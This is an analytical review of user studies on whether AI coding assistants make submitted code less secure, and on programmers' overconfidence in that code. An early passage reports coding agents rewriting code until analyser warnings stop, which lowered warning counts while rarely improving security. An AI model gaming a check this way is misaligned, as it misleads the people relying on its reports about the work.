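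Which of two sets of code appears more secure can depend on the analysis tool. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) had ten models write C and C++ code, once as a plain assistant and once as a security-minded one. CodeQL found 37 kinds of weakness in the plain code and 29 in the security-minded code, but another analyser, Snyk Code, found 10 and 12 respectively. The results differ partly because each tool has its own set of rules. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that CodeQL covers only some of the Top 25 weaknesses, so a clean result from it gives no information about the others.

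Coding agents add a further difficulty because they can run an analyser themselves and rewrite the code until the warnings stop. Lunghi and colleagues gave models such warnings on tasks where analysers were likely to raise them. The share of working programs with no warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but an AI judge that they had validated against human labels found a significant gain in security in only two. If participants' agents can use the same analyser that a study's researchers plan to score with, the score is effectively no longer hidden.

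### Auditing only the code that works

Despite these limits, Egli and Balebako chose static analysis for their comparison software because it gives the same result every time and needs no expert readers. Their software gives people and AI models the same exercise, runs each answer in an isolated environment and checks the output. It measures the code's complexity and looks for security problems, using an analyser called Ruff, only if the answer is right.

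In one trial, five OpenAI models attempted 13 Python exercises 60 times each, which should have produced 3,900 programs. The researchers could run 3,832 of them, and 2,615 gave the right answer. Only those 2,615 were checked for security, so about a third of the programs never were. Ruff flagged few problems, and these varied more by exercise than by model.

Some models never solved certain exercises, so the programs that reached the security check came from a different mix of exercises for each model. Because of the clustering, a model could look safer simply by failing the exercises in which security problems usually arise. The human programs were also selected, since the researchers took published solutions that all worked, many of them from high-ranking competitors. The researchers acknowledge this and present the trial as a test of the software, not as a finding about people and models.

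In a user study, the same rule can make an assistant look harmful even if it made no one's code less secure. Suppose each group has ten strong and ten weak programmers. Without the assistant, only the strong ones produce working programs, and five of those ten programs are secure, or 50%. With the assistant, everyone produces a working program, and five of the strong programmers and two of the weak ones write secure code, which is seven of 20, or 35%. The assistant did let the weak programmers produce eight working programs with security flaws, which matters if someone is going to use them.

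Mousavi and colleagues faced such a gap in the Gmail task, where 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of the 22 without it. They reduced its effect by also auditing programs that needed only minor repairs.

An audit can also keep failed programs in the total, as Perry and colleagues did. They report secure answers as a percentage of all participants and put answers they couldn't assess in a separate category. For the message-signing task, that category held 36% of the assisted group's answers and 14% of the control group's. This method preserves the random assignment because nobody drops out of the comparison. But a group can then have a lower share of secure answers merely because more of its code doesn't run. Researchers can report the percentages both with and without failed programs, and a result that appears in only one of them is suspect.

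### Per function, per line or per student

An audit produces a list of weaknesses. To compare groups, researchers have to divide the number of weaknesses by some measure, and in *Lost at C* the choice of divisor changes which group looks better.

The paper counts 290 severe weaknesses in the control group's 139 compiling functions (2.09 per function) and 451 in the assisted group's 204 (2.21 per function). A weakness is severe if it is in the Top 25 or can lead to one that is. These totals don't match the rows of the paper's table, which add up to 306 weaknesses in 169 functions for the control group and 443 in 226 for the assisted group. The corrected rates are 1.81 and 1.96, so the control group still has the lower rate.

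Sandoval and colleagues also calculated the number of weaknesses per line of code. They computed this rate for each student and averaged it within each group, counting either only functions that compiled or only those that also passed the basic tests. The assisted group had a lower average rate in every comparison.

| Severe weaknesses | Control group | Assisted group | Fewer in |
|---|---|---|---|
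| Per student, in compiling functions | about 11 | about 15 | Control |
| Per compiling function, as printed | 2.09 | 2.21 | Control |
| Per compiling function, from the rows | 1.81 | 1.96 | Control |
| Per function passing basic tests, as printed | 2.14 | 2.24 | Control |
| Per function passing basic tests, from the rows | 2.13 | 2.11 | Assisted, barely |
| Per line, in functions passing basic tests | | 22% lower | Assisted |

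The assisted students' programs had more weaknesses on average, mainly because these students finished more functions. Dividing by the number of functions corrects for that, but not for differences in which functions each group finished. Functions that add, remove and update items had far more weaknesses than the others, and they made up slightly more of the assisted group's work. Applying the control group's rate for each function to the assisted group's mix gives an expected 1.89 weaknesses per function, so the mix accounts for about half of the gap between the control group's 1.81 and the assisted group's 1.96.

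A rate per line has a different fault. It makes long-winded code look safer. If two functions do the same job and each has two flaws, but one takes 10 lines and the other 20, the longer one has half as many flaws per line but is no safer. Every student had the same functions to write, so the rate per function is the fairer comparison here, ideally adjusted for the mix.

The results also depend on how a severe weakness is defined. The most common weakness in the study was a missing check for a null pointer, which is disputable as a weakness. A memory leak, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs, counts as severe because it can eventually exhaust the computer's memory. In the function that removes an item, resource problems of this kind made up 28 of the control group's 49 severe weaknesses and 47 of the assisted group's 74. These totals count a leak in a shopping list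 the same as an out-of-bounds write, which could let an attacker take over the program.

The totals also obscure opposite differences in individual functions. The assisted group had a significantly higher number of severe weaknesses in the function that updates an item (3.67 per function, compared with 2.71) and a significantly lower number in the one that finds the most expensive item (0.63, compared with 1.00).

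An audit can also be too coarse to separate the groups. Mousavi and colleagues found no fully secure program in either condition, partly because every program for the encrypted connection failed to check the server's name. If they had scored programs only as "secure" or "not secure", every program would have been "not secure". They had to count each misuse separately to look for an effect of Copilot.

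### Testing whether the assisted group was no worse

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data are surprising enough to reject the assumption that two groups are the same. If they aren't, the groups may be alike, or the study may be too small to detect a difference, so a small study that finds no significant harm is poor evidence of safety.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment's side effects are not much worse than the old one's. They choose a margin, the largest increase they will tolerate, and then assume that the true increase is greater. They conclude that the new treatment is acceptable only if the data contradict this assumption.

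Sandoval and colleagues set the margin at 10%. They tested the assumption that the assisted group's average rate of weaknesses was more than 1.1 times the control group's. They took the figure from medicine because software security has no agreed threshold, and they released their data so that others could try different ones. The choice is a value judgement, since a 10% increase in severe flaws might be tolerable in a student exercise but unacceptable in a bank's software.

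For severe weaknesses per line in functions that compiled, the test gave a p-value of 0.04. This means that if the assisted group's true rate were exactly 10% higher, a result at least this favourable to the assisted group would occur about 4% of the time. For functions that also passed the basic tests, the p-value was 0.06. The usual threshold is 0.05, so only the first result is significant, although the paper's text describes both as significant. The paper gives no p-values for the two tests that covered all weaknesses, but those results were presumably not significant, since its charts mark the significant ones.

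The study could establish little, as the p-value of 0.06 shows. In those functions the assisted group's average rate was 22% lower than the control group's, but the researchers still couldn't rule out, at the usual standard, that its true rate was 10% higher. There were too few students, and they varied too much. The one p-value of 0.04 is not strong evidence either, because it came from one of four tests.

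The claim is even weaker if weaknesses are counted per function. The assisted group's corrected rate is about 8% above the control group's, which is close to the 10% margin. With 29 students in each group, the study can't rule out a true difference above that margin.

Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the security impact in this setting is small. They add in the abstract that assistants do "not introduce new security risks", a claim they kept in the version published in 2023. The first conclusion may be right. Nothing in the audit points to a large increase in weaknesses, even though the researchers traced about a third of the assisted group's bugs to suggestions that students had accepted. But the evidence for a limit of 10% comes from one significant test, on the measure most favourable to the assistant, and it is far from enough to show that assistants introduce no new risks. The researchers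 repeat that claim in their discussion, although they also say there, more cautiously, that they found no conclusive evidence of an increase and that larger studies are needed.

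## Whether assistance made submitted code less secure

The audit in *Lost at C* found no large increase in severe weaknesses in the code of students who had an assistant. In a paper that first appeared in 2022, Perry and colleagues concluded that people with an assistant wrote "significantly less secure code". Later papers usually present the two studies as contradictory.

### Five short tasks with Codex

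Perry and colleagues recruited 54 people from two American universities and four companies. Some failed a screening question or quit, which left 33 in the assisted group and 14 in the control group. Two-thirds of the 47 were undergraduates. In a panel beside the editor, the assisted group could type requests to codex-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's Codex, and copy its answers into their code. Both groups could search the web and knew that the problems were "security-related". They had two hours for six tasks.

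The researchers later dropped one task, a function to display a user's text in a browser, because its wording was too vague. The table gives the share of secure answers for the other five. The last two columns leave out answers the auditors could not assess.

| Task | Assisted | Control | Assisted, assessable only | Control, assessable only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a string (Python) | 21% (7 of 33) | 43% (6 of 14) | 24% | 50% |
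| Sign a message (Python) | 3% (1 of 33) | 21% (3 of 14) | 5% | 25% |
| Open files in one folder only (Python) | 12% (4 of 33) | 29% (4 of 14) | 13% | 33% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% (12 of 33) | 50% (7 of 14) | 50% | 70% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% (7 of 33) | 14% (2 of 14) | 25% | 17% |

The assisted group did worse on the first four tasks, however the results are counted. In the encryption task, 17 of the 33 assisted participants wrote code that the auditors rated fully insecure, compared with 2 of the 14 in the control group. Many of the 17 used an easily broken cipher, such as one that swaps each letter for another. In the signing task, the most common mistake was using a poor source of random numbers. The signing method needs a new secret number for every message, and an attacker who can guess that number can work out the signing key. The assistant often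 used a library whose documentation includes a warning that it is insecure.

On the C task, the assisted group had a slightly higher share of secure answers but also made significantly more integer overflow mistakes. Some participants solved an easier problem, for instance by printing the number instead of returning it as text, which left them fewer chances to make a security mistake.

### The flaw in the folder task

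In the folder task, one participant asked the assistant for a function that opens a file, then added an instruction to refuse files outside "/safedir". The assistant returned a function that checked how the path began, and the participant accepted it. Such a function looks roughly like this:

```python
def open_safe(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
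```

The second line compares only text, but the fourth uses the path to find a file, which may be outside `/safedir`. If someone supplies `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, the check passes because the text begins with "/safedir". The ".." then takes the operating system up a level, and it opens a list of the computer's user accounts. A symbolic link can pass the check without any dots. If `/safedir/report` is a link to a private file elsewhere, its path still begins with "/safedir".

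A secure version first resolves the path, working out its real location by removing each ".." and following each link, and then compares the result with the permitted folder. The comparison should include the final slash, because `/safedir-old/notes` also begins with "/safedir". A programmer who tested the insecure version with one file inside the folder and one outside it would see it behave correctly both times.

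Assisted participants were significantly more likely than the control group to mishandle links (p = 0.019). The researchers also watched the screen recordings to trace each mistake. In the assisted group, 73% of participants made a link mistake that the assistant contributed to, and 15% made one without it. This breakdown is weak evidence of harm without the comparison to the control group, because people who take most of their code from an assistant will also get most of their mistakes from it.

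### What "significantly less secure" rests on

The control group had only 14 people, and the 3% and 21% in the signing task represent one person and three people. A chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if the groups did not differ, gives the published p-value of 0.039, but it is unreliable with counts this small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 0.07. For the other four tasks, the difference in the share of secure answers is not significant on either test.

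Most of the significant results that Perry and colleagues report come from other categories, which vary by task. The category is the share of fully insecure answers for encryption (p = 0.017), the handling of links for the folder task, and SQL injection for the database task (p = 0.041). The researchers could choose from several categories in each task and mention no correction for testing more than one, so some differences would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance.

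The paper's text and table also give different control-group figures for the database result. In the text, 36% of the assisted group and 7% of the control group (one person of 14) wrote code open to SQL injection. In the table, the control group's figure is 21% (three people). The published p-value fits the figure in the text. With the table's figure, the p-value is about 0.3.

For each of the five tasks, the researchers also ran a logistic regression, which estimates how much the assistant changed the odds of a secure answer after allowing for security classes, student status and years of programming. (The odds are the number of secure answers divided by the number of insecure ones.) Running five tests raises the chance of a false alarm, so they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values and sets a threshold for each, here from 0.01 for the smallest to 0.05 for the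 largest in steps of 0.01. The smallest p-value was 0.018, for encryption, and the next was 0.166, so none met its threshold.

"Secure" also meant different things in different tasks. In the regression, the researchers counted partially secure answers as secure for encryption and the folder task, but as insecure for signing and the C task. They explain that the flaws in these answers varied in severity. That is reasonable, but drawing the line elsewhere could have changed the results.

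A regression on all five tasks together gives a coefficient of −0.63 (p = 0.056), which means the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.28 to 1.02 times the control group's odds, so it includes both severe harm and no harm. The interval may be too narrow, because each person contributed several answers and the researchers describe no adjustment for that.

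Random assignment did not fully balance the groups' programming experience. The paper's list of participants shows a median of four years in the assisted group and six in the control group, though about 30% of each group had taken a security class. The regression adjusts for years of experience, but two assisted participants with 44 and 48 years could have distorted that adjustment, since nobody in the control group had more than 13.

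The claim of "significantly less secure" code therefore rests on tests of particular categories in particular tasks, not on an overall test. The encryption result is fairly good evidence that this model led people to submit bad code. The other Python and JavaScript results are in the same direction, but each could easily be due to chance.

### Copilot on two C problems

In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) tested which of the two earlier conclusions held for GitHub Copilot, which then ran on Codex. Their 25 participants, 23 of them students, each solved two problems in C, one with Copilot and one without. The first problem was to write a function that signs a user in, and the second was to write one that carries out the transactions listed in a file and then renames the file. Participants had an hour for each problem and knew that they should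 write secure code.

Two reviewers searched every program for a fixed list of weaknesses, 11 for the sign-in problem and 12 for the transactions problem. The security score is 100 minus the percentage of listed weaknesses the reviewers found. Only programs that compiled and passed a basic visible test counted, which left 20 for the sign-in problem and 18 for the transactions problem.

On the sign-in problem, the median score was 81.82 both with and without Copilot. On the harder transaction problem, it was 54.17 with Copilot and 41.67 without. The researchers conclude that access to Copilot was associated with more secure solutions to the transaction problem and made no difference on the sign-in problem, but they acknowledge that neither difference was significant (p = 0.36 for transaction and 0.44 for sign-in).

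The benefit was small. The ten transaction programs written with Copilot had 5.2 of the 12 weaknesses on average, compared with 6.0 for the eight written without it. On the easier problem, Copilot users did slightly worse, with an average of 2.5 weaknesses instead of 2.1. The researchers decided to compare an easy problem with a hard one only during the study, after noticing that the transaction problem was harder. They suggest that people under pressure stop caring about security while Copilot's suggestions stay the same, but they did not test this idea.

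Later papers have overstated the certainty of this result. Mousavi and colleagues, for example, list it as "Improved security only for complex tasks", but the data are also what one would expect if Copilot had no effect on either problem.

### When nobody's code is secure

The Java study by Mousavi and colleagues, published in July 2026, is the most recent of these experiments and used a newer Copilot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each of the 44 professional developers had access to Copilot for either the encrypted-connection task or the Gmail task.

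Copilot helped people produce working code and finish faster. Everyone completed the encrypted connection, in an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. In the harder Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers produced working code with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and the average time was 23 minutes instead of 62. The difference in working code remained significant after adjusting for the developers' backgrounds (p = 0.007).

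No program in either condition was fully secure. In the encrypted-connection task, the reviewers looked for three mistakes:

| Mistake | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing an outdated version of the encryption protocol | 19 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Accepting any certificate | 2 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Not checking the server's name | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |

A server proves its identity with a certificate. The third mistake is to check that the certificate is genuine but not that the name on it is right. A program that does this will accept an attacker's server that has a genuine certificate of its own, which defeats much of the purpose of the connection.

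The Gmail programs had similar gaps. None used PKCE, a safeguard that ensures the program collecting a login code is the one that asked for it. Two developers without Copilot sent data without encryption, the only kind of mistake that appeared in just one condition.

When everyone in the control group fails, a pass-or-fail score can't show harm from the assistant, and it can show a benefit only if the assistant fixes every problem in at least one person's program.

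Counting each mistake separately has limited value. Without Copilot, 19 of 22 developers allowed an outdated protocol. Even if all 22 developers with Copilot had done so, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.23, so the study could not have detected harm on this mistake. It could have detected only a large benefit. At least ten developers with Copilot would have needed to get the protocol version right, compared with the three who did so without it.

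Sandoval (2026), first author on *Lost at C*, makes a similar point about his own study in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* He writes that a high error rate in both groups can hide the difference between them, and that "no worse than control" does not mean safe. Mousavi and colleagues say that Copilot did not seem to add security risk in their setting. Their results are consistent with that, but they would probably have looked much the same if Copilot had added risk.

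### A larger trial with room for a difference

Jost and colleagues had the largest sample. They chose its size in advance, calculating that 159 developers would give them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They hired freelancers to write part of a small Python web application in which users register, log in and keep a list of websites, and asked all of them to pay attention to security. A third of the freelancers used no AI, a third used free Gemini and a third used paid Gemini.

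Each program received a point for each of five weaknesses it avoided. Programs from developers without AI averaged 1.81 points, those from free Gemini users 2.07 and those from paid Gemini users 2.26. The overall difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.077). The researchers scored only the 138 programs that worked, so the sample was smaller than planned.

The individual weaknesses differ much more than the totals:

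| Share of working programs with the weakness | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Running a user's text as code in a web page | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Accepting requests forged by another website | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Nearly everyone left the application open to forged requests, so that row has the same problem as the Java study. More people stored passwords safely, and the groups differ clearly on this measure. Nineteen of 47 programs written without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17 of 91 written with Gemini. The researchers report no test for this row, but a chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.006. That is weaker evidence than it appears, because the row was picked out after seeing the numbers. On this evidence, Gemini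 probably helped with password storage and made little difference to forged requests.

### Explaining the disagreement

Egli and Balebako call the findings of these studies "fragmented" and point out that they vary with the study's design. The five controlled studies differ in almost every respect:

| Study | Assistant | Language | Participants | Result without AI | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
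| *Lost at C* | code-cushman-001 (Codex) | C | 58 students | 1.8 severe weaknesses per function | 2.0 |
| Perry and colleagues | codex-davinci-002 (Codex) | Python, JavaScript, C | 47, mostly students | 14% to 50% secure, by task | 3% to 36% |
| Asare and colleagues | Copilot (Codex) | C | 25, mostly students | 2.1 and 6.0 weaknesses per program | 2.5 and 5.2 |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Copilot (GPT-4o) | Java | 44 professionals | None fully secure | None fully secure |
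| Jost and colleagues | Gemini, free and paid | Python | 159, mostly professionals | 1.81 points of 5 | 2.07 and 2.26 |

**Language.** The two studies that used only C found no clear harm, and neither did Perry and colleagues on their own C task. One possible reason is that programmers make so many memory mistakes in C without help that an assistant adds few more. Sandoval warns that the result could reverse for server-side web code, where injection and login flaws are more common. Jost and colleagues tested such code, and both SQL injection and insecure password storage were less common with Gemini. Using an assistant to write Python code that works with a database therefore doesn't always make the code less secure. But Gemini is newer than Codex, so their study can't show how Codex would have affected the same task.

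Perry and colleagues describe the model in *Lost at C* as less powerful than theirs. Their study still found the worse security result, so a weak model does not explain the harm. Neither of the two studies with later models found harm. This is consistent with assistants having become safer, but two studies are few, and one of them could hardly have detected harm. People also used the assistants differently. Perry and colleagues' participants copied answers from a separate panel, while the students in *Lost at C* accepted short continuations of their own typing. None of the five studies varied only the way people used the assistant.

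Differences between tasks are the best supported explanation, because tasks differ within studies as well as between them. In Perry and colleagues' study, the assisted group used the same model throughout, yet did much worse than the unassisted group on encryption and no worse on the C task. With Gemini, the effect depended on the type of weakness. In encryption or signing, the choice of one library or cipher can determine whether the whole answer is secure, so if an assistant habitually chooses badly, most people who accept its choice will fail. The security of a shopping-list program depends on dozens of small decisions, and an assistant will get some of them right and others wrong.

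The encrypted-connection task also depends on a few decisions, but Copilot did no visible harm there because people without it made the same mistakes. An assistant's insecure suggestions make code less secure only where programmers would otherwise have written safer code.

Both *Lost at C* and the study by Perry and colleagues relied mainly on students, so professional experience can't account for their different conclusions. Experience could still affect how much an assistant helps or harms. In Jost and colleagues' study, developers with no security experience seemed to benefit more from AI. They averaged 1.80 points without AI and 2.68 with paid Gemini, while those with experience averaged 1.81 and 2.00. Each of these four groups had between 19 and 31 people, too few to rely on. One might have expected assistants to harm beginners most, because in Perry and colleagues' pooled regression,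 not having taken a security class lowered the odds of a secure answer by about as much as having the assistant did.

People's poor performance without help explains the null result in Java well, but it only partly explains the result of *Lost at C*. Almost every student in that study made the same mistake in the function that turns a list item into text, so that function could not show a difference between the groups. But *Lost at C* also counted weaknesses across the whole program, and that count could have risen much further.

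Sampling error could explain much of the remaining disagreement between the two studies. Perry and colleagues' pooled estimate is compatible with no effect, and the sample in *Lost at C* was too small to rule out a modest increase in weaknesses. The studies measure different things, so their numbers can't simply be averaged, but their data conflict much less than their abstracts do. Both would fit a small or moderate harm from Codex that is worst in tasks that depend on a single security choice.

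### Coding agents

The five controlled studies cover two Codex models, Copilot on Codex and on GPT-4o, and the free and paid versions of Gemini. In all of them, the assistant suggested code or answered requests while a person put the program together. No published experiment appears to have compared the security of code from programmers with a 2026 coding agent and programmers without AI.

Other kinds of study do cover agents. The 15 engineers in *From Preventive to Reactive* used Gemini CLI, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. How long they had worked with AI tools did not reliably predict how secure their work was. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the agent made their code better or worse.

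*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined publicly deployed applications made by "vibe coding", in which an agent writes nearly all the code. It reports that 91% of them had at least one vulnerability and that about two-thirds of the 1,186 vulnerabilities were of critical or high severity. These figures don't show whether the agents made the applications less secure, because code written without AI can be insecure too, as every such program was in the Java experiment.

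*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a comparison. It collected nearly 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to make their work with agents public. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The records show which lines the agent wrote and which the developer wrote. The researchers ran the static analyser Semgrep on the code before and after each change and counted the new warnings. Changes in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the code introduced about 3.8 times as many warnings per line as changes written entirely by the developer, and about 3.2 times as many as changes the two wrote together.

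That is a large gap, but nobody assigned the work at random. Developers may have an agent write a whole new login page and make small corrections to existing code themselves, and a login page offers more opportunities for security flaws whoever writes it. The developers who wrote all their own code still used an agent for tasks such as explaining code or finding bugs, so they are not a control group without AI. Finally, the measure is a count of Semgrep warnings, which proved unreliable in Firouzi and Ghafari's test.

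## What programmers believed about the code they submitted

People sometimes knowingly submit insecure code because they ran out of time or did not care. To find out whether participants mistakenly believed their code was secure, researchers ask them to rate it and compare the ratings with the hidden score. Perry and colleagues, for example, asked how far participants agreed with the statement "I think I solved this task securely". Mousavi and colleagues sum up the result as "security overestimation", which could mean several things.

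### Three meanings of overconfidence

Programmers can be overconfident in three senses. The simplest is believing that their faulty code is sound. In the second, programmers with an AI assistant are surer of their code than a control group without one, even though their code is no better. In the third, programmers feel as sure of their bad code as of their good code, so their confidence does not help predict whether the code is sound.

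An invented experiment shows how programmers' beliefs about the security of their code can differ from its actual security. Sixty programmers write one program each: 20 without AI, 20 with assistant A and 20 with assistant B. In each group, ten programs are secure and ten are insecure. The table shows how many programmers believe their program is secure.

| | Authors of secure programs | Authors of insecure programs | All authors |
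|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 12 of 20 |
| Assistant A | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 16 of 20 |
| Assistant B | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 12 of 20 |

In every group, some programmers who wrote insecure code believed it was secure, including four in the control group, who had no AI, so a mistaken belief alone is not evidence against an assistant. Assistant A made programmers more confident without making their code more secure. Their confidence was still informative, because those who wrote secure programs were 40 percentage points more likely to believe their code was secure than those who wrote insecure ones, the same gap as in the control group. Programmers with assistant B were no more confident overall than the control group, but their confidence did not indicate whether their code was secure. A reviewer with time to inspect only a few of their programs would learn nothing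 by asking them which ones to check.

A researcher who looked only at the insecure programs would find that six out of ten programmers with each assistant believed their code was secure, compared with four out of ten without an assistant. That comparison can't distinguish assistant A from assistant B.

Psychologists also speak of calibration. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) gives an example of perfect calibration, in which people who report 70% confidence across a set of judgments are right about 70% of the time. Calibration is different from the ability to tell good code from bad. If the users of assistant B gave every program a 50% chance of being secure, they would be perfectly calibrated but unable to say which programs were secure. The studies of submitted code can't measure calibration because participants rated how strongly they agreed with a statement, and a rating of 4 out of 5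 doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

### Belief in the Codex study

On all five tasks in Perry and colleagues' study, the assisted participants rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs. This comparison includes every participant, so it keeps the benefit of random assignment. On four of the tasks, the assisted group wrote fewer secure answers, so the code did not justify its higher ratings.

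The correctness results don't explain why people with an assistant felt good about their programs. On three of the tasks, a smaller share of the assisted group than of the control group wrote correct code: 67% against 79% for encryption, 55% against 64% for signing, and 52% against 64% for the database. On every task except the folder one, assisted participants also rated their incorrect answers as more correct than the control group rated its own.

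The evidence is still weak. The researchers published no significance tests for any of the ratings. The five results go in the same direction, but they are not independent, because they come from the same people, and someone who is modest about one task is probably modest about the others. With 14 people in the control group, two or three unusually modest ones could have lowered its average on all five tasks.

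The researchers also compared only the people whose answers were insecure. On the encryption task, those in the assisted group rated the security of their answers 3.5 on average, compared with 2.0 in the control group. Only two people in the control group wrote fully insecure encryption code, so the 2.0 average comes from two ratings.

A larger sample would not fix this comparison, because random assignment makes the two whole groups alike but not the people who failed in each. If the assistant leads fairly capable people into insecure answers, they will be among those who failed in the assisted group, while similar people in the control group will have succeeded and so be left out of the comparison.

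Suppose each group has 14 people. Two know they struggle with encryption and rate themselves 2, and the other 12 rate themselves 4. Without an assistant, only those two submit insecure code, so the average rating for insecure answers is 2.0. With an assistant, five of the others also accept a bad cipher and still rate themselves 4, so the average for insecure answers rises to (2 × 2 + 5 × 4) / 7, or about 3.4. The gap is nearly as large as the one in the real study, even though the assistant made no one in the example more confident.

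The assistant in this example causes harm by making people's code worse while their confidence stays the same, so five more people now hold a false belief about their code. A warning meant to reduce their confidence would address the wrong problem, or at least not the original one.

Perry and colleagues report in their abstract that people with an assistant were more likely to believe they had written secure code, a claim based on everyone in both groups. In their conclusion, they report that these people were more likely to rate their insecure answers as secure, a claim based only on the insecure answers. The claim in the abstract is better supported.

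### Trust and insecure answers

The assisted group also rated how much they had trusted the AI to produce secure code. On every task, people with insecure answers reported more trust than people with secure ones. The averages were 4.0 and 1.5 for the folder task, and 3.53 and 1.0 for the signing task.

The lower ratings come from only a few people. Four assisted participants solved the folder task securely, and only one signed the message securely, so the 1.0 is a single person's rating. The auditors rated none of the signing answers as fully insecure, so the 3.53 must include people whose answers they called partially secure. Still, the 2.5-point gap on the folder task is large, and the difference went in the same direction on all five tasks.

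Trust may have led people to accept bad code, but the same pattern would appear even if it had not, because participants rated their trust after they had done the work. Someone who noticed that ".." could bypass the assistant's folder check would have repaired it, and would then have had a good reason to report little trust. Someone who missed the flaw would have had no such reason, even if both had started with the same opinion of the assistant.

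Differences in knowledge could also explain the pattern. Perry and colleagues report that people who solved the folder task securely tended to know already how to resolve a path, or to have looked it up on the web. That knowledge makes an answer more secure and also makes the assistant's mistakes easier to notice. By contrast, one participant who was very weak in JavaScript "trusted the machine to know more than I did". That trust may have been reasonable given how little they knew, and they might have written insecure code even without an assistant.

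The link between trust and insecurity also appeared on the C task, but uncritical copying can't explain it there because, by the researchers' measure, no one copied the assistant's output directly into their answer. Trust could still have played a part, since some participants adapted the assistant's code and the researchers traced several mistakes to it.

A stronger test would measure trust before the work begins, or vary it by random assignment, for instance by telling half the participants that the assistant often makes security mistakes. If that half then had a better hidden score than the others, lower trust would be the likely cause, provided the message did not also teach them what to look for.

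### Belief among professional developers

After each task, Mousavi and colleagues asked their 44 developers, in almost the same words, whether they agreed that their program was secure. No program was fully secure, so everyone who agreed was mistaken. The table shows how many agreed.

| Task | Copilot | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | With | 14 | 7 | 1 |
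| Encrypted connection | Without | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| Gmail | With | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| Gmail | Without | 14 | 3 | 5 |

Across the two tasks, programmers expressed confidence in 31 of 44 ratings with Copilot and 31 of 44 without it. Copilot users rated their code insecure less often (three ratings against eight) but gave more neutral answers. Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect of Copilot on these ratings. Even with the tasks pooled, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.2 for the difference between three and eight.

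When the ratings are averaged, as in the Codex study, the result for the encrypted connection is just under 4 both with and without Copilot. Everyone's program worked on that task. For the Gmail task, the average was about 4 with Copilot and 3.5 without, which looks more like the earlier finding. But more than half of the developers without Copilot had failed to write a fully working Gmail program, and a developer whose program doesn't run has an obvious reason not to claim that they solved the task securely.

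Both studies give good evidence of the simplest kind of overconfidence, since many participants thought their code was secure when the auditors found it insecure. Such overconfidence was just as common among the Java developers who had no AI, so it can occur without an assistant.

The claim that an assistant makes people more confident is less certain. The Java study doesn't clearly support it, but can't refute it either, because the study was small and its participants and model differed from those in the Codex study. The published ratings don't show whether Codex raised confidence and the newer Copilot didn't, or whether the difference in the Codex study was partly due to chance.

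Neither study shows much about whether programmers were more confident in secure code than in insecure code. The Java study had no secure code for comparison, so a developer who disagreed that their code was secure might have spotted a flaw, or might have said the same about perfect code. The all-or-nothing standard also hides differences between insecure answers. For the encrypted connection, a few developers avoided two of the three mistakes and missed only the check of the server's name. If they agreed that their code was secure, they were counted as wrong, just like someone who had made all three mistakes. In the Codex study, some tasks had too few secure answers for a useful comparison.

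Experiments in which researchers supply both good and bad material are better suited to the question. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers assessed AI-written assertions, or statements about how a piece of code behaves. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were similarly confident about both. This result doesn't necessarily apply to submitted programs, because people may know more about code they have put together themselves.

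In the Java study, developers with less programming experience had less accurate beliefs about their code, but the trend was not significant. Jost and colleagues noticed that freelancers with security experience tended to write less secure code, and suggest that they may have been overconfident and paid less attention. Their own scores fit this explanation poorly, because developers with and without security experience did almost equally well without AI. The large gap was among those who used paid Gemini, so any overconfidence would have to concern how experienced people worked with the assistant.

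### Trust on tasks that most people failed

In *CentaurEval*, Luo and colleagues report that the 45 participants generally agreed that they trusted Copilot's code suggestions and that its explanations were reliable, with average ratings of 4.09 and 4.22 on a five-point scale. Participants' confidence in their solutions was 1.60 points higher when they worked with Copilot than when they worked alone. Yet 62 of the 90 solutions written with Copilot failed the hidden tests.

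Some of the increase in confidence was justified, because more solutions passed with Copilot and the average share of tests passed rose from 34% to 50%. The figures can't show whether confidence rose too much, since 1.60 points on a rating scale can't be converted into percentage points of passing tests. Performance and overestimation can also rise together. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people performed better with AI but overestimated their performance by a wider margin.

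The timing of the questions is a bigger problem, because participants answered them only once, after finishing all four tasks. The same questionnaire asked how accurately the evaluation report had reflected their performance, so they had apparently seen their scores by then. They mostly accepted those scores, rating the accuracy of the correctness score at 4.20 for the tasks with Copilot. The average trust rating of 4.09 therefore probably doesn't mean they believed their failed programs worked. They may have meant that Copilot was dependable for routine code, even if the overall solution had missed a requirement or run too slowly.

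Participants also rated each way of working as a whole, not each program, so the ratings can't show whether people were more confident in the solutions that passed, or whether those who trusted Copilot most submitted the most faulty code.

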